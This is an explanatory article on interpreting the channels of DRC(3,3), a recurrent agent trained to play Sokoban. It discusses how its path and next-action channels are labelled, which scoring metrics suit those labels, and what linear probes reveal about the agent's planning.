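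The review *Persistent Activity During Working Memory From Front to Back* points out that a brain area receiving a changing code would also have to keep track of how each neuron's meaning changes. It adds that this may be less of a problem than it looks, because some combination of neurons can keep the same meaning while the individual neurons change. DRC(3,3) has a similar constraint, since every kernel that reads L2H27 has the same weights at all three ticks. A weighted sum of channels may therefore be stable even though L2H27 alone is not.

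The sequence of values can carry information. In data from one monkey's visual cortex, *The illusory simplicity of the feedforward pass* (2026) compared linear decoders, which received a single pattern of activity, with recurrent decoders, which received 20 successive slices of 10 milliseconds each. The recurrent decoders identified the category of an image more accurately. They were less accurate when the slices were shuffled, and no more accurate than the linear decoders when every slice was the same. If the same is true of some DRC channels, activations from a single tick will not be enough to label them.

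### Near and distant moves

When two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, DRC(3,3) stores the later push in a long-term channel until the earlier push is done. If both pushes were equally active in the short-term channels, which control the next few moves, they would compete.

Taufeeque and colleagues traced the hand-over for a square with a push to the right followed by a downward push. Before the first push, the long-term channel L0H14 represents the downward push, and the short-term channel L0H9 represents the push to the right. L1H17, the short-term channel for downward pushes, stays nearly inactive.

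During this period, L0H14 is already sending a signal to L1H17 through the j and o gates. L0H9 blocks it by adding a large negative value to the input of L1H17's j gate. This holds the gate close to 0, so hardly anything enters the cell state.

Some invented numbers show how effective this is. Suppose the other inputs to the j gate add up to 1.5 and L0H9 contributes −4. Then j is sigmoid(−2.5), or about 0.08. If i = −0.8, o = 0.7 and nothing is carried over from the previous step, the hidden state is about −0.04. Without L0H9, j is sigmoid(1.5), or about 0.82, and the hidden state is about −0.40.

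The block disappears when the agent pushes the box one square to the right and steps into the box's previous square. At the next tick, the encoder's kernels detect the change and delete the completed move from the plan by adding activation with the opposite sign. L0H9 is no longer active at the square, the j gate opens, and the signals from L0H14 and from L0H2, another short-term channel, reach L1H17. The downward push is now in the short-term plan.

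This account is based on contributions to each gate, averaged over many squares with this sequence of pushes. The order of events fits the account well, but Taufeeque and colleagues don't report the most direct test, which would be to remove L0H9's activation at the square before the first push. If the account is right, removing it should make L1H17 become active too early.

A code for memory can change in two ways, and *Stable and Dynamic Coding for Working Memory in Primate Prefrontal Cortex* found both in monkeys. Some neurons change what they prefer, while others keep their preference but hand over to other neurons. L2H27 is an example of the first. The hand-over from L0H14 to L1H17 resembles the second, because each channel keeps its meaning while the network stores the downward push first in one and then in the other.

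A researcher who looked only at L1H17 would conclude that the network had not planned the downward push until the square became free. A path channel's label should therefore include a time range as well as a direction. One way to estimate the range is to test how well the channel predicts moves at each distance into the future.

The long-term channels don't all behave alike. According to the notes, L0H14 fades once other channels start to represent the push, whereas L0H24 stays active after the short-term channels have taken over, so a high value in L0H24 can mean either a near or a distant push. In L2H13, the signal for a distant push to the right fades 5 to 10 moves before the push. L2H21 represents moves to the right that the agent will make much later and helps subtract them from L2H26, the GNA channel for "right", so that only near moves remain there.

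### Several channels for one direction

The 20 box-movement channels represent only four directions. They are spread unevenly over the layers, and the asterisks mark the long-term ones.

| Push | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | L0H13, L0H24* | none | L2H6 |
| Down | L0H2, L0H14*, L0H20* | L1H14*, L1H17, L1H19 | none |
| Left | L0H23*, L0H31 | L1H11, L1H27 | L2H20 |
| Right | L0H9, L0H17 | L1H13, L1H15* | L2H9*, L2H15 |

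Some of the duplication comes from the split between near and distant moves, and some probably comes from the 3×3 kernels. Each convolution can extend a planned route by only one square at each end. If a single layer stored the route, the route could grow by at most one square per end each tick, or three per move. If all three layers store their own versions, each can extend the route and pass it up to the next, so the route can grow by up to three squares per end each tick, or nine per move. Taufeeque and colleagues likewise conclude that separate plans in each layer let the network search further.

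The table only partly fits this explanation, because no box-movement channel represents "up" in layer 1 or "down" in layer 2. Some combined-path channels cover these missing directions. L1H8 responds to up and down pushes that are coming soon, and L2H18 responds to down pushes and left pushes.

Taufeeque and colleagues also found this duplication in four other DRC(3,3) networks trained from different random starting weights, with 21 to 28 box-movement channels and 6 to 8 agent-movement channels. Any large network can duplicate information like this. Duplication is the opposite of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has channels.

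Duplication means that one channel rarely contains the whole plan for a direction. It also makes single-channel experiments hard to interpret, because removing a correctly labelled channel may have little effect if others carry the same information. The usual remedy is to group the channels for a direction, but we have to correct each one before combining them. For the three short-term "down" channels, this means moving L0H2 one square right and L1H19 one square down, then reversing the signs of L1H17 and L1H19. Adding the raw channels would spread each push over three squares, with mixed signs.

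### Six sets of numbers for each channel

"Channel 26 of layer 0" can refer to the hidden state, the cell state or any of the four gates. According to the notes on L0H26, the hidden state represents the agent's square. In the same channel, the cell state c and the gates i and o represent all the agent's future positions, while the gates j and f respond to the agent, targets and some walls. Taufeeque and colleagues put the channel in the entity group, which is right for the hidden state but leaves out the future positions in c, i and o.

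Some unlabelled channels are also easier to interpret outside the hidden state. In L0H12, the hidden state has only a "very very faint" trace of horizontal moves, but i and o clearly represent a box's future pushes to the left and right. In L0H11, the output gate represents pushes to the right. The "no label" group therefore consists of 21 channels whose hidden state nobody could interpret, but whose gates may still have a recognisable function.

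The differences arise because each gate has its own weights and function. The hidden state h is the most natural to label, since every convolution and the MLP take it as input. The cell state c at a square directly affects only the same channel at the same square, so information that exists only in c can't reach the rest of the network until the output gate passes it into h.

Taufeeque and colleagues also found that the cell state looked much like the hidden state, and that the agent could still solve most levels after they replaced the cell state carried into each move with its average. They therefore simplify the update to

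h ≈ o · tanh(μ + i · j)

where μ is a constant average contribution from the old cell state. When they need to explain how a pattern in h arises, they break it down into the contributions of i, j and o. The simplification doesn't mean that the network has no memory, because the previous hidden state still reaches all the gates through the convolutions.

Bush and colleagues probed only the cell state, whereas in 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues probed the hidden and cell states together, using 64 values per layer at each square. This choice of input may partly explain differences between their results.

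These choices also raise the risk of finding a label that fits by chance. With 25 offsets, two signs, three ticks and six sets of numbers, a researcher can view a single channel in 25 × 2 × 3 × 6 = 900 ways, although many are nearly identical.

### Drift over an episode

In L0H20, a long-term channel for downward pushes, the activation in the upper right corner starts at 0.47, falls to about 0 within a few steps, and reaches 0.7 much later. The corner is a wall, so no box can move down from it. Counting every value above 0.4 as a planned push would give one false positive at the start of the episode and another near the end.

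A recurrent network can easily produce a steady rise. Suppose that at some square the cell state starts at 0, the forget gate has a constant value f below 1, and each tick adds the same small amount s. After n ticks the cell state is

c = s · (1 − fⁿ) / (1 − f)

With f = 0.98 and s = 0.01, the value is about 0.23 after 10 moves (30 ticks) and 0.42 after 30 moves, and it levels off at 0.5. This process could produce the timer-like rise in the walls of L1H9, or the rise could come from the kernels that feed a layer's previous hidden state back into it. Taufeeque and colleagues don't say which. Neither explains the fall and later rise in L0H20 without another input that changes over time.

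Other agents trained by reinforcement learning have units of this kind. *Temporal encoding in deep reinforcement learning agents* found "time cells", which are active at a particular moment in a delay, and "ramping cells", whose activity changes steadily throughout the delay. When the task also involved moving around, the same population of units carried information about elapsed time, location and the earlier stimulus. A researcher who recorded such a unit in only one situation could easily mistake a response to elapsed time for a response to location or the stimulus.

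Path channels in DRC(3,3) can also seem to track time. As the agent solves a level, fewer moves remain, so a path channel has fewer active squares and its average over the board falls, even if the channel's meaning never changes. The network may also use these averages to estimate future reward. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues predicted that estimate almost perfectly from channel averages, and they suggest the averages reflect how many squares the agent has yet to step on.

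The direction probes exclude the first five steps of each episode because the plan is still forming. This removes noisy data, but also the period in which the network evaluates routes it later drops. A correction that discards less data would be to subtract each square's average value at each step, calculated over many levels. Another would be to add the step number to the 17 features in the regression, none of which measures time. If the coefficients for future moves then stayed the same, drift would not explain the match.

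## Scoring a channel against a proposed label

A label such as "high at a square if a box will move right from it" makes a prediction for every square of every board. In Sokoban, a program can check all these predictions against the recorded game. A score sums up the result in one number, which can be used to compare channels or rival labels for the same channel. The common scores measure different things, so a channel can do very well on one and badly on another.

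### Hits, misses and false alarms

The simplest scores treat a channel as a yes-or-no detector. The researcher corrects the channel for its offset and sign, picks a threshold, and counts a square as active if its value is above the threshold. Every square then falls into one of four cases:

- true positive (TP): the channel is active and the label applies
- false positive (FP): the channel is active but the label does not apply
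- false negative (FN): the channel is inactive but the label applies
- true negative (TN): the channel is inactive and the label does not apply

Three scores follow from these counts:

- precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of a channel's active squares where the label applies, and recall is the share of the label's squares where the channel is active. Raising the threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It lies closer to the lower of the two, so it is high only when both are high.

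In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues scored L2H29, the PNA channel for "up", as a detector of the agent's upward moves. Its precision was 95.7%, so the agent nearly always moves up next when the channel is active. Its recall was 88.1%, so the channel misses about 12% of upward moves. Its F1 is therefore 2 × 95.7 × 88.1 / (95.7 + 88.1) = 91.7%. They scored six other labels the same way.

| Channel | Label | Precision | Recall | F1 |
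|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2H29 | Next move is up | 95.7 | 88.1 | 91.7 |
| L2H8 | Next move is down | 98.4 | 80.8 | 88.8 |
| L2H27 | Next move is left | 85.5 | 84.6 | 85.1 |
| L2H3 | Next move is right | 97.0 | 86.9 | 91.7 |
| L2H17 | Targets | 97.8 | 97.7 | 97.8 |
| L2H7, positive values | Boxes and targets still to be solved | 94.9 | 90.8 | 92.8 |
| L2H7, negative values | Targets that already hold a box | 91.6 | 94.6 | 93.0 |

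The two rows for L2H7 show that its positive and negative values are both good detectors. Taufeeque and colleagues do not state the activation thresholds behind these scores. If they chose each threshold to give the best F1 on the same data, the scores are slightly too high. Each of the four PNA channels has nearly the same value at every square, so the 100 squares of a board amount to roughly one observation.

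Papers differ in which quantity they call precision and which they call recall. The Sokoban papers treat the channel as a prediction of the label. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* treats the label as a prediction of the channel's activity, which swaps precision and recall but leaves F1 unchanged. For example, the perfect recall of the label "floor" for L1H13 would be perfect precision in the Sokoban papers.

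Another score that doesn't depend on this choice is intersection over union (IoU), which Bau, Zhou and colleagues used in *Network Dissection* (2017) to label the channels of image classifiers. They collected images with concept labels for individual pixels, *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* explains, and measured how far each channel's active area overlapped with each concept:

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

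Intersection over union (IoU) is the area where the channel is active and the concept is present, divided by the area where at least one of these is true. Maps in Sokoban are compared the same way, using squares instead of pixels. IoU and F1 always rank labels in the same order, because F1 = 2 · IoU / (1 + IoU). L2H29's F1 of 91.7% corresponds to an IoU of about 85%.

None of these formulas includes true negatives, so a channel gets no credit for being inactive in walls and other places where nobody would expect it to be active.

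### AUC and rare labels

The area under the curve (AUC) removes the need to choose a threshold. The curve in question plots the share of the label's squares that a channel detects against its share of false alarms, for every possible threshold. The area under it has a simpler meaning. Take one square at random where the label applies and another where it doesn't. The AUC is the probability that the channel is higher at the first square, with a tie counting as half:

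AUC = (pairs in the right order + ½ · tied pairs) / all pairs

A channel unrelated to the label gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1.

AUC can make a poor detector look good when the label is rare. Suppose a label applies to 200 of the 10,000 squares in 100 snapshots of a 10×10 board, and the channel is either on or off at each square. If the channel is on at 90% of the labeled squares (180 true positives) and 10% of the other 9,800 (980 false positives), its AUC is 0.90. But its precision is 180 / 1,160, or about 15.5%, and its F1 is 2 × 180 / (200 + 1,160), or about 26%.

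The same channel looks much better when the label is common. The right-hand column below has the same 90% hit rate and 10% false-alarm rate, but the label applies at 2,500 squares.

| Score | Label applies at 200 squares | Label applies at 2,500 squares |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| AUC | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Precision | 15.5% | 75.0% |
| F1 | 26.5% | 81.8% |
| IoU | 15.3% | 69.2% |
| Correlation | 0.35 | 0.76 |

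AUC is unchanged because it depends only on the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. This is an advantage if we only want to measure how well the channel separates the two kinds of square. If we also want to know how much we can trust an active square on a real board, precision and F1 are more useful.

F1 has the opposite weakness, since it depends heavily on how common the label is. A detector that is always on gets an F1 of 2p / (1 + p), where p is the share of squares to which the label applies. That is about 4% for the rare label and 40% for the common one. "Next move is up" applies to roughly a quarter of moves, so the F1 of 91.7% for L2H29 isn't comparable with the F1 of a path channel, whose label might apply at 2% of squares.

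### How far ahead path channels predict

In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues used AUC to test the time range in their labels. They measured how well the path channels predict box and agent moves at different numbers of steps ahead. The short-term channels have a high AUC for moves up to about 10 steps ahead. The long-term channels have a high AUC for moves more than 10 steps ahead, until the end of the episode. The next-action channels have an AUC of nearly 100% only for the next move.

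AUC is a sensible choice here because it barely penalizes a path channel for not specifying the exact time of a push. Suppose L1H13 is equally active at three squares along a row, and the next push starts from one of them. For the label "a box moves right from this square at the next step", only that square is positive. It beats the 97 inactive squares and ties with the other two active ones, so the AUC is (97 + 1) / 99, or 0.99. Precision for the same label is only one in three, even though the channel is behaving exactly as a path channel should. However, a high AUC at several distances doesn't show whether the channel also represents the order of the pushes.

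The curves also need careful reading because the outer wall may inflate the AUC. The wall takes up 36 of the 100 squares, and no box can be there. A channel that was equally active at every square inside the wall and inactive in the wall would carry no information about the route, but its AUC for a single push would still be (36 + 31.5) / 99, or 0.68. Taufeeque and colleagues don't say whether they left out the wall squares. If they kept them, the realistic baseline is well above 0.5.

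The mix of levels also changes along the curve. Only an episode with at least 50 moves left can contribute to the score for 50 steps ahead, while the median solution to a training level is 30 moves long. The curve therefore covers all episodes at its near end but only unusually long ones at its far end.

### Regression on board and movement features

Taufeeque and colleagues also scored every channel with the regression they had used to find the offsets, which has five features for the current board and 12 for future moves. The score is the correlation between the channel's actual value h and the regression's prediction p:

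r = Σ (h − mean h)(p − mean p) / √(Σ (h − mean h)² · Σ (p − mean p)²)

where the sums run over all squares and time steps. A correlation of 1 means that the prediction rises and falls exactly in line with the activation. Its square is the share of the channel's variation that the features account for. No threshold is necessary, and the score takes account of how active a square is.

They repeated the regression with only the five board features. The table gives each group's average correlation, in percent. The agent group includes the eight next-action channels.

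| Group | Channels | All 17 features | Board features only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | 66.4 | 20.8 |
| Agent movement and next action | 18 | 50.8 | 13.3 |
| Combined path | 29 | 48.0 | 23.4 |
| Entity (targets, boxes, agent) | 8 | 76.7 | 70.7 |
| No label | 21 | 40.2 | 15.5 |

Adding the future moves more than triples the average correlation of the box channels but hardly changes that of the entity channels. This fits the labels well, since the entity channels should depend on the visible board. Even so, a correlation of 66.4% accounts for only about 44% of a channel's variation.

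Taufeeque and colleagues write that the board features alone gave correlations "below 20% for all channels", and they take this as confirmation that the channels compute plans. That figure doesn't match their own table, where the correlations average 70.7% for the entity channels, 23.4% for the combined-path channels, and 27.4% for the six channels for pushes to the right. Perhaps they meant the claim to cover only the movement channels, but it would be too strong even then. The main result doesn't depend on this claim, because the gap between the two columns is large for every group except the entities.

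A more serious objection to inferring planning from this gap is that the five board features describe only one square at a time, such as whether it holds the agent, a box or an empty target. A channel might be high wherever a box has a clear run to a target on its right. That is a fact about the current board, but the five features miss it because it involves several squares. Boxes with a clear run are often pushed that way, so the channel would correlate with future pushes, and the future-move features would improve the regression's fit. A fairer baseline would also include the board features of all the surrounding squares. If the future moves still added as much, the case for a plan would be stronger.

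Some individual channels differ sharply from their group's average. L1H3 has no label, and the inspectors wrote no note on it, but its correlation is 68.3%, which is above the average for the box channels and higher than 9 of the 20 box channels. L0H5, also unlabelled, reaches 63.9%. L2H15 is labelled "box moves right", but its correlation is only 36.4%, below the average for unlabelled channels.

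L1H3 may have a clear meaning that the inspectors missed, or it may respond to so many of the features that no short description fits. The 17 regression coefficients would help decide which, but Taufeeque and colleagues don't publish them. Without them, the correlation is a weak test of any particular label. The regression can use all the features, so much of the score for a channel labelled "box moves right" could come from the agent's position. A stricter test would start with only the feature named in the label, then report how much the other 16 improve the correlation.

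A low correlation can also result from a gap in the feature list. The four GNA channels average only 37.7%, and L2H28, the GNA channel for "up", has the second-lowest correlation of all 96 channels, at 15.4%. Yet the next-action channels predict the coming move almost perfectly when scored by AUC. The correlations are probably low because no feature marks the coming move at the agent's square alone. The next-action features cover the whole grid, and the agent-movement features mark the agent's whole route. Picking out the agent's square would require multiplying two features, and a linear regression can only add them.

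Taufeeque and colleagues make a similar point when they describe the correlations as lower bounds. The features are all yes-or-no facts about what eventually happened, so they can't reflect a plan that builds up gradually, a route that the network evaluates and then discards, or the difference between near and distant moves.

### Which scores pass basic checks

Researchers have used many different scores for labels, often without explaining their choice. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* puts 18 of them into one mathematical framework and applies two tests. Both start from a unit with a label that fits it well. The Missing Labels Test removes half of the label's positive cases at random, which makes the label too narrow. The Extra Labels Test doubles the number of positive cases by adding random ones, which makes the label too broad. A reasonable score should fall in both tests. To pass, it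 must fall by at least 0.001 for more than 90% of units, both in real networks and in simulated units that match their label perfectly.

The table shows how often each score fell for real units in image and language models. It uses the Sokoban papers' names for precision and recall, and their version of AUC, in which the channel predicts the label.

| Score | Fell when label was too narrow | Fell when label was too broad | Result |
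|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 98.7% | 0.0% | Fails |
| Recall | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fails |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Passes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Passes |
| AUC | 52.8% | 100.0% | Fails |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Passes |

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* got nearly the same results when it replaced random changes to a label with real broader or narrower categories from a dictionary of word meanings.

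AUC fails when labels are rare. For a simulated perfect unit, relabeling half of the positive cases as negative lowers the AUC by 0.17 if the label originally applied to about half of the inputs, by 0.026 if it applied to 10%, and by only 0.0025 if it applied to 1%. Path labels in Sokoban are at the rare end of this range.

A high AUC is not evidence for the extra detail in a narrow label, such as L1H15's label of pushes to the right that end on a target. If the channel marked all pushes to the right, the narrower label would still get almost the same AUC. Its F1 would be clearly lower, because a label that covers only half of a perfect channel's active squares has an F1 of 67%, compared with 100% for the full label.

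Polysemantic channels raise the same problem, because a label that names only one of the things they respond to is too narrow. For L0H14, a high AUC for "box moves down" would give little information about how much of the channel's activity comes from the agent's moves to the right.

Passing both tests is a minimum requirement, so *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* also compares the scores on units whose function is known, such as the output units of a classifier. A good score should rank correct pairings of unit and label above incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0, correlation reached 0.88, F1 and IoU each reached 0.81, and the Sokoban papers' version of AUC reached 0.76. The yes-or-no scores probably did worse than correlation because a threshold discards information and no single rule for setting it suits every unit. Hidden channels may behave differently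 from output units, so this ranking is less certain than the results of the two tests.

The correlation in this comparison is between a unit and one label, so the good result doesn't apply to the regression on DRC(3,3), which uses 17 features at once. Computing the single-label correlation for each of the 75 labelled channels would be easy and would usefully complement the AUC curves.

The choice of squares matters as much as the choice of score. When half the test inputs came from the unit's strongest activations, correlation no longer passed the Extra Labels Test. Researchers using human raters often oversample strong activations to keep costs down. Oikarinen and colleagues instead use importance sampling, which corrects for uneven sampling and is about thirty times cheaper than showing raters a uniform sample. Scoring a channel in Sokoban doesn't require human raters, so there's little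 reason to use anything less than whole boards.

### Labelling channels automatically

To find out whether other networks develop the same kinds of channel, Taufeeque and colleagues wrote a program that assigns labels by AUC. For each channel, it tries each direction for the boxes and the agent, with different offsets and both signs. It accepts a label if the AUC is above 0.95. The type of label depends on what the channel predicts:

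- A short-term path channel predicts moves in the next 10 steps, and does better for the next step than for 50 steps ahead.
- A long-term path channel predicts moves 10 to 50 steps ahead, and does better for 50 steps ahead than for the next step.
- A GNA channel predicts only the next move and isn't a short-term path channel.
- A PNA channel predicts the next move from its average over the whole board.

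The program uses the middle tick for GNA channels and the last tick for the others. This matches the order in which the network computes its next move.

The program found the box and agent channels in the hand-labelled network with an F1 of 73.7%. This F1 compares the channels the program picked out with those the inspectors picked out. Taufeeque and colleagues don't give the number of matches, but the figure would fit two lists of 38 channels with 28 in common, since 2 × 28 / (38 + 38) = 73.7%. In that case, the program would have missed ten of the inspectors' channels and added ten of its own.

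They then ran the program on four more DRC(3,3) networks, trained from different random starting weights. The box and agent columns add up to the same total as the short-term and long-term columns because both pairs divide the same channels.

| Network | Box | Agent | Short-term | Long-term | GNA | PNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main network | 31 | 7 | 33 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Second | 21 | 7 | 26 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
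| Third | 28 | 8 | 31 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Fourth | 27 | 8 | 30 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Fifth | 27 | 6 | 28 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Average | 26.8 | 7.2 | 29.6 | 4.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

All five networks have many more channels for boxes than for the agent, more short-term than long-term channels, and three or four of each type of next-action channel. This similarity would be hard to explain if the labels described accidents of one training run.

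The counts are less reliable. The table gives 31 box channels for the main network, but the manual list has only 20. Taufeeque and colleagues mark this row "(Manual)", but its numbers look more like the program's output than the inspectors' counts. The row has three GNA channels, as the program found, while the inspectors listed four. It also has five long-term channels, while the inspectors marked eight.

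If the row is the program's output, at least 11 of its 31 box channels have a different manual label or none. Many of these may come from the combined-path group. A channel that marks both left and right pushes has a high AUC for either direction, because responding to the other direction barely lowers the score. L1H2 and L1H23, the two combined-path channels whose notes mention only leftward box moves, are also plausible candidates.

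A channel can meet the AUC threshold of 0.95 and still be wrong on most of the squares where it is active. Suppose a label applies to one square per board, and a channel detects it 95% of the time with a 5% false alarm rate. Its AUC would be 0.95, but it would have about five false alarms per board, so only about one in six of its active squares would be correct. Some of these false alarms might be other squares on the planned route, but others could have nothing to do with the label.

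The other four networks have no manual labels to compare with the program's results. If the program finds 50% more box channels than the inspectors did in the main network, it probably overcounts by their standard in the others too. Comparing the networks is still informative because the program applies the same rule to each.

### The problem of many comparisons

The program searches enough combinations that some will score high by luck. It covers two kinds of mover, four directions and two signs. If it also tries the same 25 offsets as the regression, that makes 400 combinations for each channel and 38,400 for all 96, before counting different time ranges.

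However, chance alone is unlikely to produce an AUC of 0.95. With 200 positive squares among 10,000, the AUC of an unrelated channel varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.02, so the best of 38,400 such scores would be around 0.58. Neighbouring squares and successive moves are not independent, which makes the effective sample smaller than 10,000. But even with a tenth as much data, the best score from chance would be below 0.8.

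The greater risk is confusing similar labels, such as a box's moves and the agent's moves one square over. Most squares on a route continue in the same direction as their neighbours, so several offsets can give similar scores. The layout of walls and floor also limits where boxes can go, so even a simple map of the board has some predictive power. Collecting more data doesn't remove these overlaps. As a result, the program can correctly link a channel to movement but misidentify what moves, where or when.

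Searching both signs adds slightly to the problem. Reversing a channel's sign turns an AUC of 0.3 into 0.7, so the better of the two is never below 0.5.

Scoring each label on levels that the search did not use, as *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* recommends, removes the advantage a label gets from being picked as the best of many. A wrong label that resembles the right one would still score well on the new levels, so it helps to report the runner-up's score too. If "box moves right" scores 0.97, it is much less certain when the runner-up, "agent moves right, one square over", scores 0.96 than when the runner-up scores 0.80.

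One could also pair each channel's activations with the moves from a different level and rerun the whole search. The outer wall is the same in every level, so the best score would show how high a channel could score from the shape of the board and the size of the search alone, without any information about the route. An untrained network would serve as a second control. Taufeeque and colleagues report none of these checks for their program.

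## Single channels compared with linear probes and sparse autoencoders

A score measures how well one channel fits one label, but it doesn't show that a single channel is the right thing to label. Many interpretability researchers expect a network to store a feature as a direction, meaning a weighted combination of many channels. If they are right, one channel's heat map mixes several features, and each feature appears clearly only in the right combination. Linear probes and sparse autoencoders are two ways to look for those combinations.

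### Directions or channels

The argument for studying directions rather than single channels starts from a proposed explanation for polysemantic neurons in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). A network may have more features to represent than it has neurons (or channels, in a convolutional network). It can then store the extra features in superposition, by giving each feature a direction that partly overlaps with the others.

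In one experiment in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a small network has to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them using a ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero. When the features are usually active, the network represents the two most important ones at right angles and drops the other three. When the features are rarely active, it stores more than two, with some interference between them.

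Rare features can share space because they are seldom active together. For example, five features can be placed at equal angles around a circle, 72° apart. If only the first is active, with a value of 1, reading along its direction gives 1. Reading along its two neighbours gives cos 72°, or 0.31, and reading along the other two gives cos 144°, or −0.81. If the network multiplies each reading by 1.45, subtracts 0.45 and applies the ReLU, it recovers 1 for the active feature and 0 for the other four. This fails when features are active together. If the first and third are both active, both come out as 0, while the inactive second feature comes out as 0.45.

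In a network like this, labelling the two axes would be hopeless, because each of them responds to nearly all of the features.

The argument for interpreting single channels depends on the layer having what Elhage and colleagues call a privileged basis, meaning that something in the architecture treats the layer's axes differently from all other directions. DRC(3,3) has layers with and without one. Its encoder lacks one because it consists of two convolutions with no nonlinear function between or after them. We could mix the encoder's 32 output channels in almost any way, undo the mixing in the kernels that take them as input, and leave the network's behaviour unchanged. There is therefore no particular reason to expect a single encoder channel to mean anything. Taufeeque and colleagues multiply the encoder's kernels into the kernels that follow and interpret the product, instead of interpreting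 the encoder's channels one by one.

In the ConvLSTM layers, the gates act on each channel separately, which favors keeping features in separate channels. Suppose a layer represented two features with the same two channels, using the pattern (1, 1) for a push to the right and (1, −1) for a push down. If the gates multiply the first channel by a and the second by b, the "right" pattern becomes (a, b) and the "down" pattern becomes (a, −b). Both always shrink by the same amount, so the gates cannot block one push while letting the other through. If each push has its own channel, closing one gate blocks that push alone. L0H9 keeps L1H17 inactive in this way until the earlier push is over.

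Both arguments concern what training favors, and the outcome depends on how many features a network needs. *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition*, a commentary on the paper, argues that training strongly favors giving each feature its own neuron when a layer has more neurons than important features. If there are more features than neurons, at least some features have to share a neuron.

Nobody knows the number of features in advance, but we can make a rough count for DRC(3,3). Four directions, two movers (box and agent) and two time ranges give at most 16 path features. The two kinds of next-action channel add eight, and the board features in the regression add five, for a total of 29. Each layer has 32 channels, so superposition may be unnecessary. However, the count includes only features that somebody has thought of, and 21 channels have no label. Path features are also rarely active,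 since no push will happen on most squares, and rarely active features can share channels with little interference.

### Probing the cell state

Bush and colleagues looked for directions in the network's activation space. They reasoned that an agent planning in Sokoban would need to represent, for each square, the direction in which it will next push a box off the square and the direction from which it will next step onto the square.

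The possible answers for both are the four directions and "never". The correct answer is known only after the episode ends, so a probe that finds it earlier is predicting the agent's behaviour.

Bush and colleagues trained separate probes for each of the three layers, using the cell state after the last tick of each move. One kind of probe reads a single square and has 160 weights, and the other reads the 3×3 patch around it and has 1,440. They trained the probes on data from 3,000 episodes and tested them on data from 1,000 episodes on other levels. As a baseline, they trained the same kinds of probe on the board itself, with seven inputs per square for its possible contents.

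The correct answer for most squares is "never", so a probe that always gave that answer would be right most of the time. Bush and colleagues therefore used macro F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the five answers. Such a probe would have a macro F1 below 20%. The table shows macro F1 in percent, calculated from their scores for the individual answers.

| Input to the probe | Agent, one square | Agent, 3×3 patch | Box, one square | Box, 3×3 patch |
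|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 80.2 | 88.5 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
| Second layer | 85.6 | 88.9 | 93.5 | 94.7 |
| Third layer | 85.2 | 89.6 | 87.4 | 93.9 |
| Board only | 22.6 | 46.2 | 25.4 | 52.3 |

The probes on the cell state do far better than those on the board. But the one-square board probe is a very weak baseline. Its only input is the contents of the square, so it has to give the same answer for every box that isn't on a target, regardless of the box's position. For box pushes, it never correctly predicts "up", "down" or "left". The 3×3 board probe is a fairer comparison, but it is still linear and can't determine whether a route is clear. A nonlinear model trained on the whole board would be a much harder baseline to beat. Without one, the gap shows that the agent has processed the board into a form from which future moves are easy to read, but not how much of that processing is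 planning.

Reading the patch instead of the single square adds between 1.2 and 8.2 points. Bush and colleagues consider this minimal, since the same change adds 24 to 27 points for the board probes. They also found little further gain from 5×5 and 7×7 patches. Their assessment is fair for the second layer, but for boxes in the third layer the patch removes about half of the remaining shortfall, so some of the information there lies on neighbouring squares.

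Displaced channels could explain part of this. In DRC(3,3), the three layer-1 channels for downward pushes have different offsets, so a probe that reads one square would receive signals about three different squares. Bush and colleagues don't report offsets for their network. Its encoder uses 3×3 kernels, so if the 4×4 kernels cause the bias in DRC(3,3), any offsets in this network should have no preferred direction.

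Bush and colleagues also reversed the two properties, so that the probe predicts how the agent leaves a square and how a box arrives on it. This lowered the scores moderately for the agent and slightly for boxes. The drop makes sense because during a push the agent steps onto the square that the box leaves, so the original pair describes one event at one place. Predicting only whether the agent or a box will use the square, and not the direction, made the task only slightly easier.

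Another set of probes read a layer's entire cell state and predicted the agent's action one to ten moves ahead. These probes had 10,240 weights each but did only slightly better than probes on the board. Bush and colleagues take this as evidence against the agent storing its plan as an ordered list of actions. The result also shows that having many weights doesn't let a probe succeed at everything.

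### What the probes imply about planning

Bush and colleagues define an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. They treat the probes' outputs across the whole board as the agent's plan at that moment. These outputs usually form connected routes from boxes to targets, although some routes have gaps.

Their best evidence that the decoded plan is more than a simple description of the board comes from thinking steps. They forced the agent to stand still for five steps in 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 ticks on an unchanged board. The macro F1 of the decoded plan rose over those ticks in all three layers. Features of the current board would have stayed the same, so the agent must have been computing something about its future moves.

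A second experiment used levels with a corridor that has one target at its entrance, and a box and another target at its far end. The agent starts next to a box that it can push straight onto the near target, but this blocks the corridor. The agent solved at least half of the levels without thinking steps when the corridor was two squares long, but needed three thinking steps to do so when it was 14 squares long. In several of these levels, the decoded route grew backward from the far end of the corridor. Once the route reached the entrance, the plan changed and the agent pushed the first box out of the way.

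Bush and colleagues conclude that the agent plans with something like a parallel bidirectional search, extending routes forward from boxes and backward from targets at the same time. They base this description on examples, some of which support it less well. The agent found another route when they added a wall across its planned one, but when they removed a wall to open a shorter route, it sometimes kept the longer one. They suggest that the agent may treat some routes as finished.

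Among copies of the agent saved every million moves during the first 50 million moves of training, those with higher probe scores gained more from thinking steps. This is weaker evidence, because many abilities improve together early in training.

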